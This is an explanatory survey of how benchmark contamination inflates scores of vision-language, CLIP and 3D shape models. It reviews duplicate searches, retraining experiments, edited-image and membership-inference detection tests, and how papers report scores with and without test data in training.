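Developers had checked for overlap long before this, and usually concluded that it hardly affected scores. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) reports near-duplicates in JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million images, for 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images (11%) and 1,648 of about 8,000 COCO images (roughly 20%). Both shares are higher than any Ramos and colleagues found for the same benchmarks in LAION, yet removing the duplicates from the ImageNet test had minimal effect on scores. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which also used JFT-300M, also reports minimal effect from removing duplicates from several other tests.

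*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, contains the most detailed of these early checks. OpenAI's researchers trained their own duplicate detector and set a separate threshold for each of 35 test datasets after inspecting the matches by eye. They then split each dataset into an overlapping and a clean subset and reported inflation as above, by subtracting the clean score from the overall score.

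"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, reports how much 35 image datasets overlapped with the model's training data. It found no overlap in nine of them, and the median overlap was 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed CLIP's overall accuracy on a dataset by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest increase was 0.6 points, on Birdsnap, a test of identifying bird species. The largest overlap, 21.5%, was on Country211, which tests whether a model can guess the country where a photograph was taken. Country211 was built from a public photo collection, part of which was also in CLIP's training data. The overlap raised accuracy on Country211 by only 0.2 points, which may be because the training text for the duplicated photos often didn't mention the location.

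Dividing the inflation by the overlap gives the approximate accuracy gap in the two CLIP cases:

| Model and test | Leaked share | Accuracy gap (points) | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP on ImageNet, all matches | 4.56% | +14.1 | +0.64 |
| OpenCLIP on ImageNet, identical copies only | 0.54% | +6.0 | +0.03 |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet, identical copies only | 1.58% | −51.0 | −0.81 |
| CLIP on Birdsnap | 12.1% | about +5 | +0.6 |
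| CLIP on Country211 | 21.5% | about +1 | +0.2 |

### When the whole benchmark comes from a training set

Many newer benchmarks take all their images from a public dataset. For a model trained on that dataset, *s* is 100% and the inflation equals the accuracy gap. The score would be 14 points too high if the gap matched OpenCLIP's on ImageNet, but about 1 point too high if it matched CLIP's on Country211. The formula can't be used to tell which estimate is closer, because measuring the gap requires clean images for comparison and the benchmark has none.

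A gap measured on one test may not carry over to another, because it depends on whether the text that accompanied an image in training helps answer the test question. A web caption such as "golden retriever puppy" nearly gives away an ImageNet label, whereas the captions of Country211's photographs often left out the country. Few captions mention which of two chairs is nearer to the camera, so the gap on a spatial benchmark with new questions seems more likely to be closer to Country211's. The gap could be much larger if the developer had also trained the model on the benchmark's own questions and answers.

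If every model had trained on the benchmark's source dataset and gained equally from it, all the scores would be too high but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when only some of the models trained on that dataset.

### Leaked images may simply be easier

The formula measures inflation correctly only if the model would have done equally well on the leaked and clean images had it seen neither. There is good reason to doubt this. The pictures that people copy around the web may be clearer or more typical than average, and a typical picture is more likely to have a near-identical neighbour among 407 million images. The accuracy gap is really a sum:

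accuracy gap = benefit of having seen the image + difference in difficulty

As a control, Ramos and colleagues tested OpenCLIP on 2,281 randomly chosen ImageNet images, and it scored 54.84%. This shows that the high score on leaked images wasn't due to a small sample size. The control doesn't rule out that the leaked images are easier, because a random group has average difficulty.

Their own figures give some support to the objection. If memorization caused most of the gap, identical copies should help the most. But OpenCLIP scored 60.15% on images with an identical copy, less than the 67.65% it scored on the larger group that also included images with near-identical copies. The caption experiment shows the opposite pattern, with a clear advantage only for identical copies, so the two results don't point to a single explanation.

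In 2021, OpenAI's researchers warned that overlapping examples may differ from the rest of a test, which makes scores on the two hard to compare. On Kinetics-700, a test of recognising actions in video, CLIP's accuracy appeared to be 20% lower on the overlapping examples, but many of these were black frames between scenes, which no model could classify. In CIFAR-100's tiny pictures, the detector often mistook different birds or planes for duplicates. The researchers suspected that other datasets had subtler differences that could hide a real effect of overlap. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises their analysis for assuming that overlapping images have the same distribution as the rest of the test. Its own estimate is also incomplete, because CLIP's training data is private and the search covered only a public collection that partly overlaps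 with it.

Testing a second model that never trained on the leaked images can separate the two parts of the gap. If that model also does better on them, the images are easier. The medical study used this method with BLIP-2, a general-purpose VLM with no known training on the medical benchmarks. The researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the correct answers for flagged and unflagged questions. The differences for the four audited models ranged from −0.22 to +0.27 on a logarithmic scale, and BLIP-2's was +0.03. The study therefore found no detectable advantage from leakage, as expected when hardly any of the flagged images were true duplicates. The same test would be more informative on the 2,281 ImageNet images, where the gap is large.

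### Removing similar images and training again

Removing the overlapping images from the training data and retraining the model gives stronger evidence. This takes a lot of compute, but the test images stay the same, so differences in their difficulty can't affect the comparison.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied CLIP and first found the usual correlation between accuracy and similarity to the training data. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, CLIP was right on 35% of the sketches with no similar picture in its training data, LAION, and on up to 69% of those with a duplicate there. To find out whether the similar pictures caused the difference, they trained new models on smaller versions of LAION.

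In one study, researchers started with about half of LAION, with internal duplicates already removed, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. The test images were then no more similar to the new training data than to ImageNet's training set.

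| Test | Training images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.66% | 68.62% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.21% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 5,735,749 | 72.90% | 69.48% |

On ImageNet's validation set, the score hardly changed. In a second version of the experiment, without ImageNet's training set, it was 62.12% both before and after the removal. This suggests that much of OpenCLIP's 14-point gap on similar images reflects their difficulty. The evidence isn't conclusive, because removing images that resembled other tests moved the same score by up to about half a point in either direction, and variation of that size could hide an effect of 0.64 points. The team had also removed duplicates from LAION beforehand, which probably reduced memorization in all the models.

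The 5.4-point drop on ImageNet-Sketch is clearer, but most of it is probably not due to leakage. The researchers removed about 160 training images for every test sketch, while only 3.1% of the sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION. The new model had mainly lost many other drawings from which it could have learned what sketches look like. It still scored 44.78%, while the researchers estimate that a model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same validation accuracy, would score about 14%. They conclude that highly similar images explain only a small part of CLIP's performance.

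*Reversible Column Networks* (2022) supports the view that unlabelled copies have little effect. Inspection of more than 10,000 suspicious pairs found about 1,200 true duplicates of test images in the model's web-crawled training data. Leaving them in raised ImageNet accuracy by less than 0.1%, which the paper attributes to the copies' lack of correct labels. If each duplicate matched a different validation image, the leaked share was 2.4%, and the formula puts the average benefit at no more than about 4 points per leaked image. That is well below OpenCLIP's gap of 14 points, though the two models were trained differently.

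The results for VLMs look different. The *FineVision* team trained a small VLM on each of four open datasets, then repeated the training without the images flagged as similar to test images. The average score on 11 benchmarks fell every time:

| Training dataset | Images flagged | Fall in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FineVision | 1.02% | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.15% | 2.7 |
| Cambrian-7M | 2.29% | 3.7 |
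| The Cauldron | 3.05% | 2.8 |

These drops are much larger than CLIP's on ImageNet. One plausible reason is that these datasets pair images with questions and answers, which are closer to the test items than web captions are. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is due to leakage, because the team reports no control that removed the same number of images at random, or the same number of equally relevant images that weren't copies. Their search also flagged charts that shared a template but contained different numbers. Those charts are legitimate training examples for chart reading, so some of the drop may come from losing them rather than from removing leaks.

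### Removing overlap from the training data

Ramos and colleagues recommend removing leaked images from the training data where possible, and otherwise from the test set. Removing them from the training data usually discards little of it. The Big Transfer team removed fewer than 50,000 of JFT-300M's images before training their largest model. *Training CLIP models on Data from Scientific Papers* removed 0.7% of the images collected from arXiv papers and 0.4% of those from medical papers. Most of the documents DatologyAI removed matched benchmarks, such as VQAv2 and MathVista, that share image sources with common training sets.

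Developers can remove a benchmark's images before training only if they know in advance which benchmarks they will use. OpenAI's researchers gave this as their reason for not removing duplicates before training CLIP. Each new benchmark would have required either another expensive training run or accepting a score inflated by an unknown amount. Developers also can't check their training data against a benchmark published after the model's release, although its images may have been public for years.

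Removing duplicates also works only as well as the search that finds them. The *FineVision* team found false matches just above their threshold and, just below it, copies of hand drawings that the search had missed. *Knowledge Transfer from Vision Foundation Models for Efficient Training* (2023) reports that duplicates remained in DataComp, a web-scale collection, after its makers had tried to remove them. The researchers ran a stricter search with two encoders and also removed images that matched any part of their target datasets.

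A dataset's makers may find overlap with benchmarks and leave it in. The *FineVision* team released their dataset without removing the flagged images because high similarity to a benchmark image doesn't prove contamination. They published their search tool and the vectors for the benchmark images so that others can remove the flagged images themselves. Developers who train on the dataset as downloaded will include those images.

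### Removing overlap from the test

Removing leaked images from the test doesn't require retraining, and outsiders can do it if the training data is public. The main drawback is a smaller test. *ViCLIP-OT* found that 401 of the 558 test images in KTVIC, a Vietnamese captioning dataset, were near-duplicates of images in the model's training set, which left only 157. For a score near 50%, that widens the margin of error from about 4 points to about 8. To compensate, the paper also tested on the 1,305 clean images left in KTVIC's training set, which the model hadn't used.

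The clean subset is different for each model because each has its own training data. Two models tested on their own clean subsets are therefore tested on different images, which may differ in difficulty. A fair comparison would use only the images that are clean for both, and this common subset shrinks as more models are added.

Leaked copies that the search misses stay in the supposedly clean subset and make the estimate of inflation too low. Suppose that 20% of a test has leaked as altered copies, that having seen an image adds 14 points to a model's accuracy on it, and that the search finds 16% of the copies. The true inflation is 2.8 points. The search flags only 3.2% of the test, and the missed copies raise accuracy on the "clean" images by about 2.4 points. Subtracting accuracy on the "clean" images from accuracy on the full test therefore gives an inflation of only about 0.4 points.

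False matches distort this estimate less. If the search wrongly removes ordinary images at random, the test gets smaller, but accuracy on the remaining images should stay about the same, and so should the estimate. The distortion is greater if the false matches are unusually easy or hard, like the black frames in Kinetics-700.

Removing overlapping images from a benchmark doesn't help when all of its images come from the model's training data. For a model trained on all of COCO, for example, this would remove every COCO photograph in CausalSpatial.

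## Vision-language models trained on test items, and how to detect it

When a model's training data is private, outsiders can't search it for test images and can only study how the model behaves. Researchers have proposed several behavioural tests for full leakage, where the questions and answers leaked along with the images. These tests are hard to evaluate on a commercial model because nobody outside the company knows whether the test data leaked. Park and colleagues (ICLR 2026) therefore deliberately trained open models on two benchmarks and checked which tests detected the leakage.

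### Contaminating two models on purpose

The team used two open VLMs with about seven billion parameters each, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMStar takes its 1,500 questions from earlier benchmarks, and RealWorldQA has 765 questions about real-world scenes. Both are meant to include only questions that require the image.

The researchers trained each model on every item of a benchmark for one, two or three passes, since developers rarely fine-tune a VLM for longer. They updated either the model's own weights or a small set of added weights, the latter with LoRA, a method that needs less compute. They chose learning rates that raised scores, so the experiment shows what contamination looks like when it has that effect, but not how often it happens.

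To detect a contaminated model without a clean copy of the model for comparison, researchers made a version of each benchmark with the same questions but new images, each of which made a different option correct.

### Editing a speed-limit sign

One RealWorldQA item shows a road and asks for the speed limit. The options are 25, 35 and 45, and the correct answer is 35. The editing works like this:

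1. A program picks one of the wrong options at random as the new answer, in this case 45.
2. GPT-4o writes a detailed caption of the scene as it would look with the new answer. It receives the question, the old answer and the new one.
3. Another program traces the outlines in the original photograph.
4. An image generator, Flux, draws a new picture from the caption. An add-on called ControlNet makes it follow the outlines, so the road and the sign stay in roughly the same place.
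5. A person keeps the new picture only if the question has one clear answer.

If the number on a sign in a test image is changed from 35 to 45, a model that memorised the original item may recognise the scene and answer 35 instead of reading the sign. Park and colleagues flag a model as contaminated if its accuracy is lower on the edited items than on the originals. The test requires only the model's answers, so anyone could run it on a commercial model.

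Writing the caption was the step most likely to go wrong. When GPT-4o wrote it from only the question and the new answer, the image generator often left out the part of the scene that the question was about, and even clean models did badly.

The table shows the scores before training and after three passes. The Qwen2-VL rows are for ordinary fine-tuning and the LLaVA rows for LoRA.

| Model and benchmark | Original items, before | Original items, after | Edited items, before | Edited items, after |
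|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, MMStar | 62.02% | 98.99% | 78.18% | 55.96% |
| LLaVA, MMStar | 37.78% | 54.34% | 69.29% | 38.18% |
| Qwen2-VL, RealWorldQA | 70.45% | 85.23% | 71.36% | 46.59% |
| LLaVA, RealWorldQA | 52.05% | 79.55% | 56.36% | 44.77% |

Both clean models did better on the edited items than on the originals, and every contaminated model did worse. The figures for Qwen2-VL on MMStar come from the paper's main results, but its appendix gives the same figures for a model trained on six benchmarks at once. For a model trained only on MMStar, the appendix gives 97.17% on the original items and 49.09% on the edited ones. The conclusion is the same with either pair of figures.

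LLaVA may have gained less than Qwen2-VL on MMStar because its weights changed fewer times. A model updates its weights once per batch, so three passes over 1,500 items gave LLaVA about 35 updates with batches of 128, and Qwen2-VL about 280 with batches of 16. When the team trained LLaVA on the six benchmarks together, its MMStar score reached 85.25% after three passes, or roughly 260 updates with batches of 128. Some MMStar questions may also have appeared twice in that mixture, because MMStar borrows from other benchmarks.

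### One pass through a large mixture

Few developers would train on a benchmark alone. In a more realistic experiment, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's usual fine-tuning data of 665,000 examples and trained for one pass over the mixture. The benchmark made up about 0.1% of the training data.

The contaminated model scored about the same as the clean model on the original items, 51.82% against 52.05%, a difference of one question out of 440. On the edited items it scored lower, 50.00% against 56.36%, a difference of 28 questions.

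The degree of contamination, defined as the number of copies of an item times the number of training passes, is 1 for every item in this experiment. It is also 1 when LLaVA makes a single pass over RealWorldQA alone, but that pass raised the score to 56.36% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 62.73% with LoRA. With ordinary fine-tuning, a second pass raised the score to 64.55% and a third to 70.68%. Repetition inflates scores, but the effect of a single exposure depends on what else the model trains on.

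The effect of training on test items probably depends on the benchmark. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, added 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, to LLaVA's fine-tuning data. Accuracy on those questions rose from 61.4% to around 70%, whether they came early, midway or late in training.

About three points of that rise may have come from practice with this kind of question, because adding 2,000 ScienceQA training questions instead of test items raised accuracy to 64.3%. The remaining six points or so suggest that seeing a test item once in a large training mixture can be enough to raise a score. ScienceQA's questions may contain more text to memorise than RealWorldQA's, whose answers are in the photograph.

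The edited images only narrowly flagged the diluted model, which scored 8 questions lower on them than on the originals. If it had answered 100 of the 440 questions correctly in only one of the two versions, a difference that large would arise by chance more than 40% of the time. The fall of 28 questions compared with the clean model is better evidence, but an outsider would have no clean model to compare against. The paper doesn't report a second training run without the test items, so ordinary variation between runs could explain part of the fall.

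### How light contamination can escape the test

The edited items are often easier than the originals. In one example, the original sign is small and barely legible, while the edited one is large and clear. The researchers wanted edited items of equal or lower difficulty so that a clean model would not fail them and be wrongly flagged as contaminated. However, easier items can also hide contamination.

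Let *g* be the number of points a clean model gains on the edited items, *i* the inflation of its original score after contamination, and *d* the fall in its edited score. The contaminated model does worse on the edited items, and the test flags it, only if:

*i* + *d* > *g*

In the diluted experiment, *i* was −0.23, *d* was 6.36 and *g* was 4.31, so the test flagged the model by less than two points. For the same clean model, *g* is 31.51 on MMStar. With the same amount of contamination on that benchmark, LLaVA would have scored about 25 points higher on the edited items, and the test would have passed it as clean.

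In one of the paper's own experiments, the test missed three of four contaminated versions of LLaVA. The task was to describe pictures in free-form text, using pairs of existing images that differ in one detail. The clean model scored 4.68 points higher on the altered images than on the originals. After one pass of training on the originals, the three missed versions still scored slightly higher on the altered images.

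A small *g* brings the opposite risk, that the test flags a clean model. Clean Qwen2-VL answered only four more of the 440 RealWorldQA questions correctly after they were edited, so the test could have flagged it with a slightly different selection of items. An outsider doesn't know *g* for a suspect model, and it varies a lot. Park and colleagues also tested four models that they assumed to be clean, and the gains on RealWorldQA ranged from 0.72 points for InternVL-2.5 to 16.18 for Phi-3.5-Vision. They took these gains as support for the method, but a gain of 16 points doesn't show that a model is clean, because the gain might have been larger without contamination.

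The main experiments also lack a control model trained for equally long on unrelated questions. Intensive training on a small dataset can damage a model's general abilities, which would lower its edited score even without memorisation. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, shows how to separate the two effects, using programming tasks without images. Singh trained two copies of each language model, gave each the answers to a different half of the tasks, and tested both on all the tasks. Since both copies had the same kind of training, the difference between them on any task measured only the effect of having the answer. Having the answer raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 points.

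The advantage in Singh's experiments persisted when the tasks were reworded or restructured but their answers stayed the same. This supports the decision to change the correct answer in the edited images, because a model can reuse a memorised answer on a new version of the question.

Another weakness is that many items are lost in editing. Image generators still render written text and complicated geometry poorly, and only 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 items and 495 of MMStar's 1,500 passed the human check. Clean Qwen2-VL scored about the same on the remaining items as on the full benchmarks, but clean LLaVA scored 3 to 5 points higher, so the remaining items are slightly easier.

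Automating the check would make the method cheaper. OpenAI's o3 model kept 294 of the RealWorldQA items, including 253 of the 440 that people had kept. The researchers call this high agreement, although o3 rejected the other 187. The contaminated models still did worse on the edited versions of the items o3 kept.

### Text-only questions, rotated options and easier options

Park and colleagues compared their method with older ones on the same contaminated models. They wanted a test that needs no clean model for comparison, works however the model was trained, and gives a stronger signal after more training passes.

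Text-only testing, which removes the images, gave inconsistent results. Clean LLaVA scored 19.39% on MMStar without images, and three passes with LoRA raised this to 30.51%. Three passes of ordinary fine-tuning instead lowered it to 8.69%, even though they raised the score with images by 13 points. That model had apparently learned to answer from the image and question together, so testing it without images did not reveal the contamination.

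A second method, CircularEval, rotates the answer options and counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every rotation. A model that has memorised "B" should fail when the answer moves to C. Contaminated Qwen2-VL still scored 92.73% after three passes, a drop of 6.26 points, almost the same as the clean model's drop of 6.06. The contaminated model had probably memorised the answers themselves rather than their letters. LLaVA trained with LoRA scored slightly higher with rotation than without. A stricter rule can't produce a higher score from the same answers, so the two measurements must have differed in some other way.

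The third method replaces the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, which are easy to rule out. A clean model's score should therefore rise a lot, and clean LLaVA gained 34 points. Its contaminated versions gained between 1 and 21 points. The method flags a model only if its score falls, so it missed all of them. The smaller gains would have been informative if compared with a clean model's.

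Three other methods, which look for memorised wording, also failed to distinguish contaminated models from clean ones. One tests whether a model can complete a benchmark question from its beginning, but Qwen2-VL became worse at this after training on MMStar.

Text-only testing can also raise false alarms. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. Leakage may explain some of this, but the researchers showed that a model can score well without it. They fine-tuned a small language model on the questions and answers, but not the images, in a chest X-ray benchmark's public training set. Using only patterns in the text, it beat the average radiologist and all the leading models they compared it with on held-out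 test questions.

The wording of the instructions also affects text-only scores. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they omitted the image without comment. Two teams could therefore get different text-only scores from the same model on the same questions.

### What MM-Detect found in open and proprietary models

Song and colleagues designed a pair of tests called MM-Detect. For multiple-choice questions, they shuffle the options so that the correct answer moves, and measure how far accuracy falls. For captions, they hide a key word and ask the model to fill it in, then repeat this after machine-translating the caption into Chinese and back. A model that trained on the caption should do better with the original wording.

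To check the detection tests, researchers deliberately trained models on ScienceQA test questions. Shuffling the answer options lowered these models' accuracy by 2.1 to 3.4 points and had almost no effect on the clean model. But the contaminated models still scored about six points above the clean model after shuffling, so most of the nine-point gain from contamination remained. Rotating the options has the same weakness.

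Park and colleagues rate these tests as failing all three of their requirements, but report no scores for them. They also describe the approach as masking images, whereas MM-Detect masks words in captions, so their rating is hard to assess.

Song and colleagues then applied MM-Detect to nine open and three proprietary models. The table shows the score change in points for the proprietary models and three of the open ones. Negative values suggest contamination. NoCaps is a captioning benchmark, and Vintage is a newer set of captioned artworks.

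| Model | ScienceQA training set | ScienceQA test set | MMStar | COCO captions | NoCaps | Vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.3 | −2.4 | +0.1 | −2.7 | +0.7 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.9 | −3.7 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −2.2 | +0.8 | −5.3 |
| idefics2-8b | −1.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 | −1.2 | −5.1 | −1.5 |
| Phi-3-vision | −0.1 | +0.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | −3.6 | −5.7 |
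| Yi-VL-6B | +1.3 | +1.8 | +5.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.9 |

They conclude that contamination is common in both groups, and generally worse in the proprietary models and on older benchmarks. Their evidence is mixed. The clearest result is for Claude on the ScienceQA training set, where shuffling turned 306 correct answers wrong and only 200 wrong answers correct. The difference is far larger than chance would explain, but developers may legitimately train on a training set.

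GPT-4o's result on COCO is weaker evidence of contamination. It lost 231 correct answers and gained 194, a difference that would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Twelve models and six datasets give 72 such comparisons, so a few results like this would be expected even if no model were contaminated.

Yi-VL gained 5.2 points on MMStar when the answer options were reordered, an increase that has nothing to do with leakage. A likely cause is that some models favour certain option letters. This bias could lower a score just as easily, so a fall alone does not prove leakage. Song and colleagues based their thresholds for minor, partial and severe leakage on experiments with LLaVA, and these thresholds may not suit a much larger commercial model.

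They also looked for leakage in the language models inside the VLMs. Given no images and told to admit when they didn't know, these models answered between 3.4% and 25.6% of MMStar's questions correctly, with LLaMA2-7B scoring highest. They took these results as a sign that the pretraining data contained text from the benchmarks. But random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so LLaMA2-7B may have guessed despite the instruction.

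### Membership scores in the medical audit

Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's output whether a particular example was in its training data. Most methods use the probabilities the model assigns to words, which many commercial services don't reveal. The June 2026 study *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* found hardly any true duplicates in its image search, and also tested such methods on open models.

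Min-K%++ uses the probabilities a model assigns to the least likely words in the correct answer. If even those are fairly high, the model may have trained on the answer. Some models are more confident in general, so the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the other models' scores. On the SLAKE benchmark, this flagged about 24% of the questions for each of two models, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision. The two models also had the same 25 highest-scoring questions, which the researchers initially took as a sign of shared training data.

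They withdrew that interpretation after adding BLIP-2, the general-purpose VLM with no known medical training. In the enlarged comparison, the method flagged 19.8% of the questions for BLIP-2, about as many as for the two suspected models, and BLIP-2's top 25 questions were the same as theirs. Two other models had unusually low scores throughout, which pulled the median down and made any more confident model look suspicious, especially on questions with short answers like "yes". In a simulation with no contamination, the method flagged 31% of the items for one model. The researchers advise against using either comparison without a baseline model that can't have seen the benchmark.

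Another test in the audit uses the order of the items in a benchmark's file. A model trained on the file may assign a higher probability to the published order than to a random one, while a model that never processed the file should not. The audit compared the published order with 10,000 random ones, but it calculated the shuffled results from saved scores for each item instead of running the models again. A positive result could therefore also occur because the file groups items by difficulty.

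LLaVA-OneVision tested positive on PathVQA, a benchmark of pathology images, but so did BLIP-2, and the researchers attributed both results to the grouping of questions by source slide. Qwen2.5-VL tested positive on SLAKE with a *p*-value of 0.0005, and neither BLIP-2 nor a second baseline, InstructBLIP, had a similar result. The researchers call this their strongest candidate for memorisation of a held-out benchmark, though still not proof that SLAKE was in the training data.

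On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, another medical benchmark, all five suspected models tested positive and BLIP-2 did not. The audit recommends treating that copy as contaminated. However, the copy contains only a training split, so if the models were trained on it, that may have been deliberate. No model tested positive on VQA-RAD, which the researchers consider the safest of the benchmarks they audited.

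### When only the image leaked

A benchmark that pairs new questions with old photographs is more likely to suffer from stimulus-only leakage, which these methods are poorly suited to finding. Park and colleagues contaminated their models with complete items. Song and colleagues define contamination as exposure to the question, with or without the image and answer, so their definition excludes a model trained only on the image.

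*OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether membership scores can identify the images a VLM trained on. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of up to 0.82. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen training image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is chance. But the training images and new images in the earlier test came from different sources or periods. In one set, a simple classifier could distinguish training images from new ones with an AUROC of 0.949 using only the pictures.

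For a fairer test, Miyamoto and colleagues built a LLaVA-style model entirely from public data and assembled 6,000 images, half from its training data and half similar images from outside it. Ten membership methods had AUROCs between 0.407 and 0.527, which is about chance. When set to wrongly flag 5% of new images, the best method caught only 7.8% of the training images. The team tested only one model, with seven billion parameters, and larger models may memorise more. Still, the result suggests that outsiders can't currently tell from a VLM's word probabilities whether it trained on a given photograph.

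When a model's training list is public, researchers can compare scores on test photographs the model trained on with scores on those it didn't. *MindVLM* (2026), which describes a system for captioning images with the help of brain recordings, includes a small check of this kind. LLaVA-v1.5 had trained on 232 of the 1,000 COCO photographs in the test. The captions scored lower on those photographs than on the other 768, the opposite of what memorisation would cause. The researchers don't conclude that exposure lowers scores, because LLaVA's training photographs tend to show more objects and are probably harder to caption. This difference could also hide a small benefit from exposure.

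The edited images could in principle detect stimulus-only leakage, because changing the picture removes any advantage from having seen the original. But a model that trained only on the photograph has no memorised answer to repeat, so *d* would be close to zero and the test would detect the leakage only if the inflation alone exceeded *g*. Even if OpenCLIP's 14-point gap on leaked ImageNet photographs were all inflation, a gap of that size would go undetected on MMStar, because *g* was 16 points for Qwen2-VL and 31 for LLaVA. For new questions about COCO photographs, such as those in CausalSpatial, a developer's list of training images is therefore much better evidence than any of these tests.

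## Reused 3D objects

A team that controls its training data can measure the effect of exposure to test objects by training the same model twice, once with those objects and once without them. Liu and colleagues did this with OpenShape, their model for connecting 3D shapes with words. They first trained it on 876,000 shapes from four public datasets, including all of Objaverse. They then trained it again without the 46,832 objects in the Objaverse-LVIS test, which had made up about 5% of the data.

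In the test, OpenShape receives 10,000 points sampled from an object's surface, turns them into a vector and picks the category, out of 1,156, whose name has the most similar vector. One version of OpenShape uses a transformer network, PointBERT, and another uses a convolutional network, SparseConv. The PointBERT version classified 46.8% of the objects correctly after training on them and 39.1% without training on them. The SparseConv version scored 43.4% and 37.0%.

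The paper's abstract reports two scores that no single version of OpenShape reached. The 46.8% on Objaverse-LVIS comes from the run that trained on the test objects, and the 85.3% on ModelNet40 comes from the run that excluded them.

### How much of the gain comes from exposure

The larger training set contained all the test objects, but it was probably also better in other ways, so leakage probably explains only part of the 7.7-point gap between the two PointBERT models. Objaverse-LVIS has an average of about 40 checked objects per category. Liu and colleagues note that some categories, such as walrus and wallet, have only a few dozen shapes or fewer in the entire training set. Leaving out the test objects may therefore remove most of the walruses, so that the second model not only has never processed the test walruses but also has few others to learn from.

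ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, which contains scans of real objects, can serve as controls because neither has a known overlap with Objaverse-LVIS. When the team added the Objaverse-LVIS objects, the PointBERT version's score on ModelNet40 fell from 85.3% to 84.4%, or roughly 20 of the 2,500 test shapes. Its score on ScanObjectNN rose from 47.2% to 52.2%. Exposure to the test objects can't explain that rise, so either the extra objects improved the model in general or the second training run turned out better by chance.

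In *Uni3D*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison using the same training shapes and a much larger model, with up to one billion parameters. The table shows accuracy without and with the Objaverse-LVIS objects in the training data. ULIP is an earlier model that Liu and colleagues retrained on these training shapes.

| Model | Objaverse-LVIS | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|
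| ULIP | 21.4% → 26.8% | 71.4% → 75.1% | 46.0% → 51.6% |
| OpenShape (SparseConv) | 37.0% → 43.4% | 82.6% → 83.4% | 54.9% → 56.7% |
| OpenShape (PointBERT) | 39.1% → 46.8% | 85.3% → 84.4% | 47.2% → 52.2% |
| Uni3D | 47.2% → 53.5% | 86.8% → 87.3% | 66.5% → 63.9% |

Results relative to the controls differ by model. ULIP improved about as much on ScanObjectNN as on Objaverse-LVIS, so there is little sign that exposure gave it an advantage. Uni3D gained 6.3 points on Objaverse-LVIS but got worse on ScanObjectNN. Across the four models, the average gain was about 6.5 points on Objaverse-LVIS, 1 on ModelNet40 and 2.5 on ScanObjectNN. Subtracting the average gain on a control from the Objaverse-LVIS gain leaves about 5.5 points for ModelNet40 and 4 for ScanObjectNN.

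This estimate of the inflation is probably still too high. ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN have only 40 and 15 categories, all common, and the models already had plenty of chairs and tables to learn from. A few dozen extra training objects from a rarer category, such as walruses, would help on Objaverse-LVIS even if none of them were in the test set, and neither control can measure that benefit.

A better experiment would add only half of the Objaverse-LVIS objects to the training data and test the model on both halves. Any gain on the half left out would come from better data, and any additional gain on the other half would come from having seen those objects in training.

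The four models rank in the same order on Objaverse-LVIS whether or not their training data includes the test objects, so exposure did little harm to comparisons between models trained under the same setting. But comparing scores across settings is misleading. OpenShape trained with the test objects (46.8%) looks almost as good as Uni3D trained without them (47.2%), although Uni3D is 6 to 8 points better when both models train on the same data.

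### Whether the answers leaked too

The leakage is likely to be full for some objects and stimulus-only for others, in unknown proportions. Liu and colleagues think the test's category labels were probably not in the training text, which would make the leakage stimulus-only, and Zhou and colleagues make the same point about Uni3D. But the training text included the name each uploader had given the object, and one name in the OpenShape paper is "Sofa". An object with that name in a sofa category would have been paired with its correct label in training. Liu and colleagues also put training texts and category names through the same kind of sentence template, so the two could match word for word.

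Text matters to the score. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Triplet Contrastive Learning for 3D Shape Understanding*, retrained OpenShape on all the shapes and got 46.9% on Objaverse-LVIS. The score fell to 26.0% without the text, but only to 45.5% without the rendered images. The drop without text doesn't show how much the uploaders' names revealed the answers, because a model needs some text to connect shapes with category names at all.

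### How a 2026 paper reports the two settings

Zhu and colleagues report results for their model, HyperCL, both with and without the test objects in training, and group the competing models the same way. They call the setting without the test objects "strict zero-shot". Reporting both settings is clearly better than quoting a single figure, because readers can compare models within the same setting.

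They also checked every label in Objaverse-LVIS by hand and found many mistakes. Their cleaned version keeps about 7,700 objects in 846 categories. On the full test, HyperCL scored 46.6% without the test objects in its training data and 54.4% with them. On the cleaned test, it scored 74.8% and 86.2%, so the gap widened from 7.8 to 11.4 points. Training on the test objects cut the share of wrong answers on the cleaned test by nearly half. Wrong labels had probably hidden part of the effect, since a model gets no credit for recognising a mislabelled object. The objects that remained after cleaning may also be more typical of their categories.

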